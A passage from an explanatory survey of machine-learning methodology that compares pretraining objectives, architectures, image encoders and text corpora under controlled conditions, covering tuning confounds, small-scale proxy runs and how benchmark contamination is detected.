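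More recent experiments fit this pattern. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that, with 100 billion training tokens, left-to-right prediction uses data more efficiently than masked training. Training left to right first and then with masked tokens also worked better than masked training alone. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of BERT-like and GPT-like models trained with the same data, architecture and recipe. It also tests whether further training on the other objective can convert one kind into the other. On MNLI, a BERT-like model with 400 million parameters beat a converted GPT-like model with a billion, and the reverse held on text-generation tasks. The better objective therefore depends on the task as well as the budget.

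### A newer architecture on an older model's corpus

Retraining models on the same data sometimes reverses their published ranking. ModernBERT, a 2024 update of BERT, reportedly outperformed DeBERTaV3, an older design, but its developers didn't disclose their training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained ModernBERT from scratch on the public 275-billion-token corpus of CamemBERTaV2, a French DeBERTaV3 model. The older design scored higher on all five French tasks, including question answering (83.0 to 81.3) and sentence inference (84.8 to 83.3). Its smallest lead, 0.3 points on recognising paraphrases, was within the variation between fine-tuning runs.

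ModernBERT trained on a trillion tokens, more than three passes through the shared corpus, while CamemBERTaV2 made only one pass, so unequal data use can't explain why ModernBERT did worse. But ModernBERT's training took only about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,700 for CamemBERTaV2. With equal GPU-hours, ModernBERT could have trained for about twice as long, which might have narrowed the gap on question answering, where its scores were still rising slowly. Some of ModernBERT's speed comes from software optimisations that nobody had yet written for DeBERTa, so the difference in GPU-hours partly reflects engineering effort.

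DeBERTaV3 also has a different training objective from ModernBERT. It learns to spot tokens that another network has replaced. The result therefore favours the older model's combination of architecture and objective, but doesn't show which of the two caused the advantage.

### Sixty-four models on one corpus

The largest of these comparisons applies the same logic to current architectures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten web corpus. The results came out in 2025 and the full write-up in November 2026. All models of the same size share a tokenizer, data order, random seed, depth and width.

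The study mainly tests Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the network, a Canon layer replaces it with

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

where each $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the sum runs over the token itself and the three before it. An ordinary transformer has to use attention, its general mechanism for relating tokens to one another, even to find out what the previous word was. Canon layers supply that directly and add less than 0.2 percent to the parameters.

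Adding Canon layers raised a transformer's average score on 13 standard benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Allen-Zhu trained each version at its two best learning rates, and the worse run with Canon layers beat the better run without them in all four combinations of model size and training length. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the plain model's final MMLU accuracy with about 28 percent fewer tokens. The Canon transformers also use a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison tests slightly more than the addition of Canon layers.

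The same 8-billion-parameter Canon model matches Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after about a fifteenth of the training tokens. Canon layers explain only a small part of that difference, which those two scores alone wouldn't show. The plain model trained alongside the Canon model scores nearly as well, and a 28 percent saving is only a factor of 1.4. Most of the difference must come from something the two models in the controlled comparison share, most likely the corpus, though Meta may also have used many of its tokens on abilities that these benchmarks don't measure.

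The other 48 runs compare linear models, which keep a fixed-size running memory, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token. Gated linear attention lets the old memory fade and adds each new token to it. Gated DeltaNet compares each new token with what the memory already holds and writes only a correction. Allen-Zhu compared improved versions of both, with the same memory size and parameter budget. DeltaNet led by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the 13-benchmark average without Canon layers. Adding them brought the two within 0.3 points of each other at every size, although DeltaNet still led by about a point on MMLU at the largest. Much of DeltaNet's apparent advantage may therefore come from making the last few tokens easier to retrieve, which Canon layers do more simply.

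In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, which trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for academic work, almost none of these differences were visible. The gain from Canon was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. A careful team could have concluded at that size that Canon layers have no effect. The later runs used at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, and Allen-Zhu can't say which of the two made the gain visible.

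Even when models share a training corpus, a benchmark can fail to show differences between them. In Allen-Zhu's comparison, almost all the linear models matched or beat the plain transformer on average across the standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave each model a short passage stating someone's year of birth, followed by 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for the year. Transformers answered correctly at least 99.5 percent of the time, and linear models between 72 and 98 percent. The standard benchmarks didn't reveal this weakness because they mostly measure what a model remembers from training.

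### The same images with and without captions

CLIP, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to match images with their captions, while DINO and its successors learn from images alone. Developers of systems that answer questions about pictures usually choose a CLIP-type model to process the images because it scores better. But CLIP models have typically trained on billions of web images and DINO models on far fewer, so the captions might not explain the higher scores.

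Fan, Tong and colleagues (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025) used both methods to train models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same two billion web images. The image-only models are the Web-DINO family, one of which appeared earlier as a competitor to DINOv3. They tested each model by freezing it, attaching it to the same language model, training the combination to answer questions about images, and averaging its scores on 16 benchmarks.

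Among released models, Meta's DINOv2 averaged 47.9 on these benchmarks and MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, averaged 54.8. When both methods were trained on the same images, with 2 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2, with Web-DINO at 50.8 and CLIP at 53.0. CLIP improved little beyond 3 billion parameters, but Web-DINO kept improving and was ahead from 5 billion. The lack of captions therefore explains less of DINO's deficit than comparing the released models suggests, and perhaps none of it at large sizes.

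An experiment at a much smaller scale found more benefit from captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes. The two scored almost equally on ImageNet (65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO), but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7 to 54.1) and led by 7.5 points on questions that require reading text in an image. Fan and colleagues also found CLIP ahead on text and charts at 2 billion parameters (36.1 to 26.8). That gap closed only when a 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO had processed 8 billion images. The two studies are compatible if captions mainly help a model learn sooner.

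In both studies, "the same data" means the same images. CLIP also received a caption for each image, which somebody had to write. The comparison is a fair test of two ways to use the collection for a developer who already has captions, but a developer with unlabelled medical scans would have to include the cost of writing them when considering CLIP.

The choice of shared corpus can also favour one method. Fan and colleagues took theirs from MetaCLIP, a collection assembled for training CLIP, which makes Web-DINO's success more impressive. They then kept only the 1.3 percent of images that contain charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on those, showing it each image about 77 times. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, well above CLIP's 36.1. The improvement shows how much the choice of images matters. But they didn't retrain CLIP on the filtered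 images, so the result is only weak evidence of which method would do better on charts.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually know best how to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for their own training method. Allen-Zhu's plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than a transformer of the same size that Nvidia had trained on the same corpus for the same number of tokens. Some of that gap may come from differences in testing, because Nvidia's score is the one the company reported. But the two baselines still differ by about three times the 0.8 points that Canon layers added at that size. If Allen-Zhu had compared the Canon model with Nvidia's published baseline, the improvement would have looked about four times as large, even though both models had trained on the same data.

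A new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) can look better than it is if the optimiser it is compared with is poorly tuned. Developers have claimed that their new optimisers save 29 to 50 percent of training compared with AdamW, the usual choice. Allen-Zhu cites work by Wen and colleagues, who tuned AdamW properly and found that one leading group of these optimisers saved at most 9 percent in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

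Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO with the same learning rate, which might favour one of them, just as mild weight decay favoured diffusion language models. It is sounder to search for good settings separately for each method, with similar effort, as Nityasya and colleagues and Allen-Zhu did. This multiplies the number of runs, and Allen-Zhu had the resources to vary the learning rate but not to repeat runs with different random seeds as well.

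### The cost of retraining baselines

At small scale these comparisons take little compute. Liu and colleagues needed four GPUs for three days. Nityasya and colleagues compared three models that were already about five years old, using 8,700 GPU-hours for pretraining and 1,100 for fine-tuning, which they describe as equivalent to training ten BERTs. Each of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen of the 64 models were that size, so those alone cost about $1.6 million. An 8-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of leading laboratories, and Ai2's first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost more than all sixteen together.

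The same problem arises in smaller fields, where budgets are also smaller. Tabular foundation models predict missing entries in a table, such as whether each customer will cancel a subscription, from the table's labelled rows and without further training. Developers pretrain them largely on artificial tables from a random generator, called a prior, and each team tends to use its own. *FTFM* (Grabocka, October 2026) introduced a new architecture that came first of 29 methods on the classification part of BeyondArena, a benchmark of real tables. Grabocka acknowledges that this doesn't show the architecture is better, because the competing models had different priors, training budgets and preprocessing. Retraining them on FTFM's data would answer the question, but Grabocka calls this "infeasible" with the computing available. Training FTFM alone took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

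Grabocka made a partial comparison with a competing model, TabICLv2. Its developers had released their generator of artificial tables, so the first stage of FTFM's training could use the same tables and the same number of training steps. FTFM then predicted held-out tables from that generator better than TabICLv2 did. But FTFM has 122 million parameters and TabICLv2 has 28 million, so the difference in size could explain the result. The test tables were also artificial, and a better fit to the generator may not carry over to real data.

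Training only the new model, on a corpus already used to train its rival, takes much less compute than retraining every rival. Antoun and colleagues also did this with CamemBERTaV2. The method works only when the rival's developers have released their data, and it leaves the rival's settings and training length unchanged. Nityasya and colleagues therefore recommend that the field agree on public pretraining corpora of several sizes. Developers could still use private data for their best models but would also release a version trained on a standard corpus, which later teams could compare against without training it themselves.

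## Comparing pretraining datasets with the same training method

Researchers can also keep the training method fixed and change the corpus, which can have a large effect on scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two filtered web corpora, FineWeb-Edu and their own DCLM-Baseline. After about 280 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, and the DCLM-Baseline model scored 50.8 percent. After half as many tokens, the scores were 26.3 and 38.3 percent. Using DCLM-Baseline instead of FineWeb-Edu for the shorter training run therefore raised the score by 12 points, slightly more than the 11 points gained by training on twice as many FineWeb-Edu tokens.

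### What counts as the same amount of data

Li and colleagues gave both corpora the same number of training tokens, which is only one way of making two amounts of data equal. Researchers can match:

- the size of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the model
- the number of distinct tokens, which depends on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens)
- the number of tokens processed in training, which includes repeats
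- the compute, which also depends on the size of the model

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, have 1 billion parameters each and are trained on the same 400 GB of text. P's tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and Q's averages 5, so one pass over the text is 100 billion tokens for P and 80 billion for Q. To use the same compute for both, Q's developers train it on a quarter of the text a second time.

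| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct text | 400 GB | 400 GB |
| Distinct tokens | 100 billion | 80 billion |
| Tokens processed | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Text processed, with repeats | 400 GB | 500 GB |
| Compute ($6ND$) | $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs | $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs |

P and Q were trained with the same amount of distinct text, the same number of processed tokens and the same compute. But P has 25 percent more distinct tokens, and Q has processed 25 percent more text. If Q scores higher, a developer who counts processed tokens will conclude that Q did better with the same amount of data, while one who counts processed bytes will conclude that Q had more data.

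Training token counts can include repeated passes over the same text, which makes them much larger than the number of distinct tokens in the dataset. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on about 2.28 trillion tokens, which were four passes over a corpus of 570 billion.

Tokens can also represent different things in different datasets. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave language models a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining, either on web text or on grids of cells that change according to random rules. They matched the number of tokens, training steps and FLOPs, but a token of web text is a word or part of one, while a token of grid data is a two-by-two patch of cells. It is therefore hard to say in what sense, other than compute, the two warm-ups contained the same amount of data.

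The usual way to choose between text corpora is to train a model of the same size on each, with the same tokenizer and the same number of tokens processed, which also matches the compute. This suits a developer with plenty of text and a limited budget. A developer with little text would care more about what a model can learn from a given number of bytes, however many passes it takes.

### Quality at a fixed quantity

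Researchers mostly define one corpus as better than another if a model trained on the same number of its tokens scores higher. DataComp-LM, a contest based on this definition, provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose the training text but can't change the training or evaluation code.

The contest has five compute scales. At the smallest, a 412-million-parameter model trains on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 26 hours on one H100 chip. At the largest, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trains on 276 billion tokens, which takes 7,300 H100-hours. In the filtering track, all entrants at a given scale start from the same random subset of the pool, which holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on. A separate mixing track allows outside sources, as a track of the ImageNet challenge did.

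The limit on the starting pool keeps the small contests realistic. Without it, a participant could pick the best 8 billion tokens out of 16 trillion, keeping less than 0.1 percent of the text. A filter that strict would leave too little text for a trillion-token training run.

Li and colleagues measured the effects of several steps in making a corpus by changing one step at a time. Their Core score is the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

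| Change to the corpus | Model size | Core before | Core after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract text from the web pages again, instead of using Common Crawl's own extracts | 1.4B | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Add a quality classifier to rule-based filters | 1.4B | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Keep the classifier's top 10 percent of pages instead of its top 20 percent | 6.9B | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Add Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources to C4, an older web corpus | 1.4B | 23.7 | 25.9 |
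| Add the same sources to DCLM-Baseline | 1.4B | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The last two rows show that a source's value depends on the corpus it is added to. Wikipedia and books improved a weak web corpus but displaced better text from a strong one.

The classifier is a simple program that scores a page by its words and word pairs. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half examples of good text and half random web pages, and then used it to score the rest. The choice of good examples mattered a lot. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reached a Core score of 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia pages, and 41.0 when they were instructions with answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Some of that gain may come from the text resembling the benchmarks rather than being cleaner or more informative. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality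 were of limited use for choosing pages, so "quality" in this research differs from an editor's sense of the word.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text. When the number of training tokens is fixed, this makes room for pages the model would otherwise have missed, and it also reduces memorisation. The choice of deduplication method seems to matter less than the choice of filter, since the two methods Li and colleagues compared came within 0.2 Core points of each other.

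Filtering and deduplication reduce the amount of distinct text, so a long enough training run has to repeat what is left. Previous research found that a model can make about four passes over a corpus before repeats become noticeably less useful than new text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared repeating DCLM-Baseline with making one pass over the larger, less filtered corpus it came from, keeping the model size and the number of tokens processed fixed. Repeating DCLM-Baseline could do worse once there were fewer distinct tokens than the usual 20 or so per parameter.

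The trade-off arises sooner in languages with less text on the web. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examines it for German, with a training budget of 100 billion tokens. That budget can be used for broad web text or for about 3.6 passes over a dense core of 28 billion tokens. A strict filter that works best in a short run could therefore be the wrong choice for a long one, so a claim that one corpus is better than another needs to specify the training length.

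### Nine corpora under one recipe

DataComp-LM mainly compares ways of filtering one pool, but developers often have to choose between finished corpora released by different groups. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) compares nine of these. Three of the nine are made largely from openly licensed text, and the researchers added two of those three after the project first appeared in September 2025.

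They trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, using token budgets of 50 billion, 300 billion and 1 trillion. Models with the same size and token budget share a tokenizer, architecture and training settings, and differ only in their corpus. The main comparison uses 300 billion tokens at all four sizes. They also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens on each of the three best corpora.

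The main score is the average accuracy on eleven benchmarks. For the 300-billion-token runs, the ranking was roughly:

- Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM-Baseline, both heavily filtered web text
- FineWeb-Edu and the English part of HPLT 2.0, also web text
- The Pile and SlimPajama, two older collections

Results varied among the openly licensed corpora. CommonCorpus scored lowest of the nine datasets, and Comma-0.1 scored somewhat higher but still well below the leaders. MixtureVitae nearly matched FineWeb-Edu at the largest size. The table gives scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, and an extra column gives the average without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

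| Corpus | Tokens | All eleven tasks | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 67 | 52 | 60 | 69 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1 trillion | 64 | 40 | 47 | 68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 60 | 32 | 23 | 67 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 57 | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 56 | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| Comma-0.1 | 300 billion | 50 | 27 | 21 | 56 |
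| CommonCorpus | 300 billion | 47 | 25 | 19 | 53 |

At 300 billion tokens, the choice between CommonCorpus and FineWeb-Edu changes the average by 10 points. Training on FineWeb-Edu for more than three times as long adds only 3 points. At this size, a poor choice of corpus can lower the average by more than a large increase in compute would raise it.

The differences between good corpora depend heavily on two tasks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. After training on a trillion tokens, Nemotron-CC-HQ leads FineWeb-Edu by 7 points across all eleven tasks, but by only 2 on the other nine. MixtureVitae nearly ties with FineWeb-Edu across all eleven, but trails it by 5 points on the other nine. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae, which have the strongest MMLU results, both contain a lot of instruction-like or reasoning text.

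Nezhurina and colleagues released their models, intermediate checkpoints and code, so anyone with a new corpus can compare it with the existing ones without retraining the released models. A 1.7-billion-parameter run on 300 billion tokens takes about 2,900 hours on H100 chips, which is expensive for a university group, and nine such runs would cost far more.

### How often small runs pick the better corpus

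Most developers can't train a full-size model on every candidate corpus, so they train small models and assume that the corpora will rank the same at full size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this assumption holds. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, and the project took about 820,000 H100 hours.

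Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of corpora that the small models put in the right order:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } (\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B)\,(y_A - y_B) > 0}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_A$ is the score predicted for corpus $A$ from small models, and $y_A$ is the average score of the three 1-billion-parameter models trained on it. The product is positive when the same corpus has both the higher predicted score and the higher average score.

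Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80 percent of the pairs of corpora correctly, using roughly a fortieth of the compute of the larger models. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order, while random guessing would misorder about 150. Many of these mistakes are probably between corpora with similar scores, where choosing the wrong one would lower the score only slightly.

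The reliability of small runs varies a lot between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, even tiny models could predict how the corpora would rank. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the 1-billion-parameter runs were under way. Small runs predict rankings well on benchmarks where scores differ widely between corpora or vary little between seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 points on most tasks for some corpora. With that much noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 2-point lead on one task is weak evidence that one corpus is better.

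Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability small models gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. This probability can rise well before a model starts getting questions right. Using it raised decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks from about chance to 80 percent, but didn't help with two maths benchmarks. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several small sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

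Li and colleagues found similar results when they compared ten ways of selecting data. The scores of 6.9-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 412-million-parameter models, 0.96 with those of 1.4-billion ones and 0.98 with those of 2.8-billion ones. Researchers still rely on the smaller models. For example, *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), which selects pages by their position in the network of links between websites, uses DataComp-LM's fixed recipes at the two smallest scales.

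Small runs are least reliable for ranking unfamiliar corpora, as MixtureVitae shows. It was near the bottom of Nezhurina and colleagues' ranking at 0.13 billion parameters but rose to the level of FineWeb-Edu and HPLT at 1.7 billion, while the conventional web corpora mostly kept their places. Its developers put much more maths, code, reasoning and instruction data into pretraining than usual, and the smallest models may be unable to benefit from it. Most of the 25 corpora in DataDecide are variants of a few web collections, so the 80 percent figure may be too optimistic for a corpus this unusual.

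### Shared settings or separately tuned ones

All these comparisons use the same training settings for every corpus, which may favour some corpora over others. Nezhurina and colleagues checked how much the training recipe matters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had already trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Nezhurina and colleagues trained their own models on the same two corpora and ran all four through the same tests, so the results cover every combination of recipe and corpus.

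| Average of eleven tasks | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face recipe, 350 billion tokens | 50.6 | 54.1 |
| Open-sci-ref recipe, 300 billion tokens | 54.8 | 56.7 |

FineWeb-Edu is better with either recipe. But if Hugging Face had released only its FineWeb-Edu model and the other group only its C4 model, readers might have concluded that C4 was the better corpus, because the C4 model scores higher (54.8 to 54.1) despite training on fewer tokens. FineWeb-Edu's advantage also shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.9 with the second recipe, although some of that change could be noise.

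The second recipe may not suit all nine corpora equally well. Nezhurina and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest validation loss when they trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of C4 and FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is one of the nine corpora, and C4 is an extra reference. They did not retune the settings for the other corpora, so the models trained on MixtureVitae, for example, used a learning rate selected on ordinary web text. They acknowledge that "holding a component fixed does not make it neutral." Their tokenizer is also fixed, and it may need more tokens to represent some kinds of text than others.

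There is good evidence that the learning rate can change how pretraining datasets rank. Wang and colleagues reversed the order of two corpora by slightly raising a small model's learning rate, a result that König and colleagues cite as a warning that conclusions about data can flip. The corpora were DCLM-Baseline and a version of it with a stricter filter against repetitive pages. The original filter drops a page if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than 10 percent of its characters. The stricter filter lowers that limit to 3 percent, with similar cuts for shorter sequences. DCLM-Baseline did better at the lower learning rate, both in validation loss and on five benchmarks, and the stricter version did better at the higher one.

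Larger models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures of web text that resembles Wikipedia and web text that doesn't. At a high learning rate, a mixture with 70 percent Wikipedia-like text appeared to be best. When they tuned the learning rate for each mixture, an even split had a validation loss more than 0.05 lower than that mixture's.

A simplified calculation for one training step shows how the order can reverse. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

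$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla \ell$ and $\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the training and validation text, and $H$ describes how the validation loss curves. The first term lowers the loss if a step that helps with the training text also helps with the validation text. The second term usually represents the cost of overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

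Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss by $-10\eta + 30\eta^2$ on corpus A and by $-8\eta + 10\eta^2$ on corpus B. At $\eta = 0.05$, A reduces the loss by 0.425 and B by 0.375, so A looks better. At $\eta = 0.2$, A reduces it by 0.8 and B by 1.2, so B looks better. Both results are correct, but a researcher who tried only one learning rate would not see that the ranking depends on it.

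Wang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare corpora at their best settings. If $\theta(D_i; \lambda)$ is the model trained on corpus $D_i$ with settings $\lambda$, the best corpus is

$$D_{i^*} = \arg\min_i \; \min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta(D_i; \lambda))$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of settings that the developer can afford to try. This matches what companies do in practice, since one team usually picks the corpus and another then tunes the training for it.

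Nezhurina and colleagues decided against tuning settings separately for each corpus in their comparison. If researchers searched harder for good settings on one corpus than on another, the scores would partly reflect the search. Separate tuning would also make the models less useful as common reference points, because anyone comparing a new model with them would have to search about as thoroughly.

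A comparison with shared settings therefore also depends on how well those settings suit each corpus, while one with separate tuning depends on how well the researchers searched. Wang and colleagues reduced the second problem for their larger models by giving every corpus the same search budget, a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Even then, the grid might contain excellent settings for one corpus and only mediocre ones for another. This approach also takes a lot of compute. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs, with no model larger than about 1 billion parameters.

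Separate tuning makes the most sense when the kinds of data are very different. Lee and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for each of their warm-ups, because there is little reason to expect settings that suit web text to suit grids of cells. Models warmed up on 164 million grid tokens ended up predicting ordinary text better than models warmed up on as many web-text tokens. This result would be much less convincing if they had tuned only the grid warm-up.

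For ordinary text corpora, a remedy that takes less compute is to train the small models with a very low learning rate. Wang and colleagues used rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The first term of the approximation then dominates, which makes the ranking of the corpora more stable. Across their 23 corpora, the rank correlation between the small models and tuned larger models rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92. They tested only single-pass training, so the method may not work for a corpus that developers plan to repeat.

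Li and colleagues seem to consider the problem less serious, since their experiments suggested that improvements to a dataset are largely independent of the training settings. The two findings may be compatible. Many of Wang and colleagues' 23 corpora are closely related, including ten variants of the Pile and four of DCLM-Baseline, and a change of settings can easily reorder corpora that are nearly tied. A gap of 13 points on MMLU, like the one between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, is much less likely to disappear. But Wang and colleagues' objection applies to DataDecide, which also used the same settings for every corpus at each size. Its 80 percent figure measures how well small runs predict larger ones trained the same way, and the larger runs might rank the corpora differently after tuning.

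### What a ranking of corpora can support

In König and colleagues' terms, replacing one corpus with another is the treatment $a$, and everything else in training belongs to the recipe $\psi$. The experiments in this section estimate the effect of $a$ for a particular $\psi$. With open-sci-ref's recipe, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averages 67 percent on eleven tasks with Nemotron-CC-HQ and 64 percent with DCLM-Baseline. It is reasonable to call Nemotron-CC-HQ the better corpus for training a similar model, but this is a guess if the model is a hundred times larger, uses a different tokenizer, or makes ten passes over the data.

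König and colleagues note that several studies have found scaling laws for model and dataset size to hold only while the composition of the data stays the same. A developer who has measured how scores improve with compute on one corpus therefore can't simply use the same curve to predict the scores of larger models trained on another.

A developer with a different training recipe can still use a published ranking to shortlist a few corpora, then train on each with settings tuned for it. The shortlist has to be long enough to include the best corpus. When Wang and colleagues selected only the top few corpora from small runs at standard learning rates, the best of those could have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best of all 23.

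## When pretraining data resemble the test

A corpus can raise a benchmark score because the model learns more from it or because it resembles the benchmark. Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae both include instruction-like text. Few people would call pretraining on such text cheating, but most would object to a corpus that contained the MMLU answers.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Leakage is broader and includes any way that information about the test data reaches a model during training, even if no test item does. Training on the test task means choosing training data or methods based on the kind of task in a benchmark, without using the test items. The last term comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who studied 56 language models and proposed fine-tuning all of them on the task before testing.

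### Four kinds of resemblance

The most obvious resemblance is a test item that appears in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data and found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The puzzles were in the data for the reinforcement-learning stage, and Ai2 had reported ZebraLogic scores for Olmo. Outsiders could find the error only because Ai2 publishes its data, and Ai2 has since fixed it. Knowingly training on test items and then reporting the score as a test result is malpractice. Doing so by accident is not, but it makes the score just as unreliable.

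A near copy is the same problem in different words. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a list of lists into one plain list. Olmo's corpus contains a function that does this, but it calls itself repeatedly while the MBPP solution uses a loop, so the two share little text. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a near copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that definition, every MBPP problem has at least one near copy in Olmo's data, as do at least 76 percent of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

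It is hard to blame a developer when pretraining data include a standard exercise such as flattening a list, which a useful coding model should have seen. Rewording test items to get them past a filter, by contrast, would be malpractice. In both cases, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

Training and test data can also come from the same source. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) took both its logic test and some of its training data from ProofWriter, a pool of questions that the team had assumed was used only for evaluation. Of the 450 test questions, 175 shared a sequence of 13 words with the training data. Removing those questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points depending on the model, so the overlap had distorted comparisons between models as well as their individual scores.

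The remaining questions still came from the same pool as the training data, which is ordinary practice in machine learning. The ImageNet organisers also split one collection into training and test images. This is legitimate when every competitor has the same training portion, but misleading when only one of two models has trained on the benchmark's source and both scores are presented as zero-shot.

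Pretraining data resemble a test most loosely when they share only its type of task. Li and colleagues used benchmark scores to choose the "good" text for DCLM-Baseline's classifier, but the scores affected only what kind of text was included. This is legitimate preparation, and most developers probably do something similar. But if only one of two developers does it, it confounds a comparison of their training methods.

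### How evaluators look for overlap

The usual check is to search the training data for word sequences from the test items. OpenAI used 13-word sequences for GPT-3 and 50-character matches for GPT-4. The results depend on such choices. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the GPT-3 analysis and a study of the C4 corpus used different sequence lengths and standardised the text differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

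Filters that match word sequences miss most near copies. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the near copies they had confirmed. The GPT-3 method would have removed 6.1 percent of the near copies for Codeforces and 0.1 percent for MBPP. All the filters together would have removed 10.9 percent for Codeforces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

To find the near copies, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then had a language model judge the closest matches. This found much more, but embedding 260 GB of text, which was only 1 percent of Olmo's pretraining data, took two days on eight H100 chips. The language model also missed 30 percent of the Codeforces pairs in which, according to human annotators, one problem was a special case of the other.

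Most developers don't release their corpora, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a test item. One flags items whose tokens have unusually high probability overall. The other, Min-k%, uses only the least probable tokens, such as the bottom fifth, because text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few tokens with very low probability. Both methods require access to the model's probabilities, and both can wrongly flag easy or commonplace text as memorised.

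A third method uses the order of the items. If a model has trained on a benchmark file, it may assign the items a higher probability in their published order than when they are shuffled. Comparing the two gives a proper statistical test, but it can't detect paraphrases or items that entered the corpus one at a time.

Evaluators can also compare scores on the original items with scores on rewritten or new ones. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. However, the sample is tiny, and the recent problems may have been harder. New items also become less reliable for this comparison once developers train models on newer data, which may contain them.

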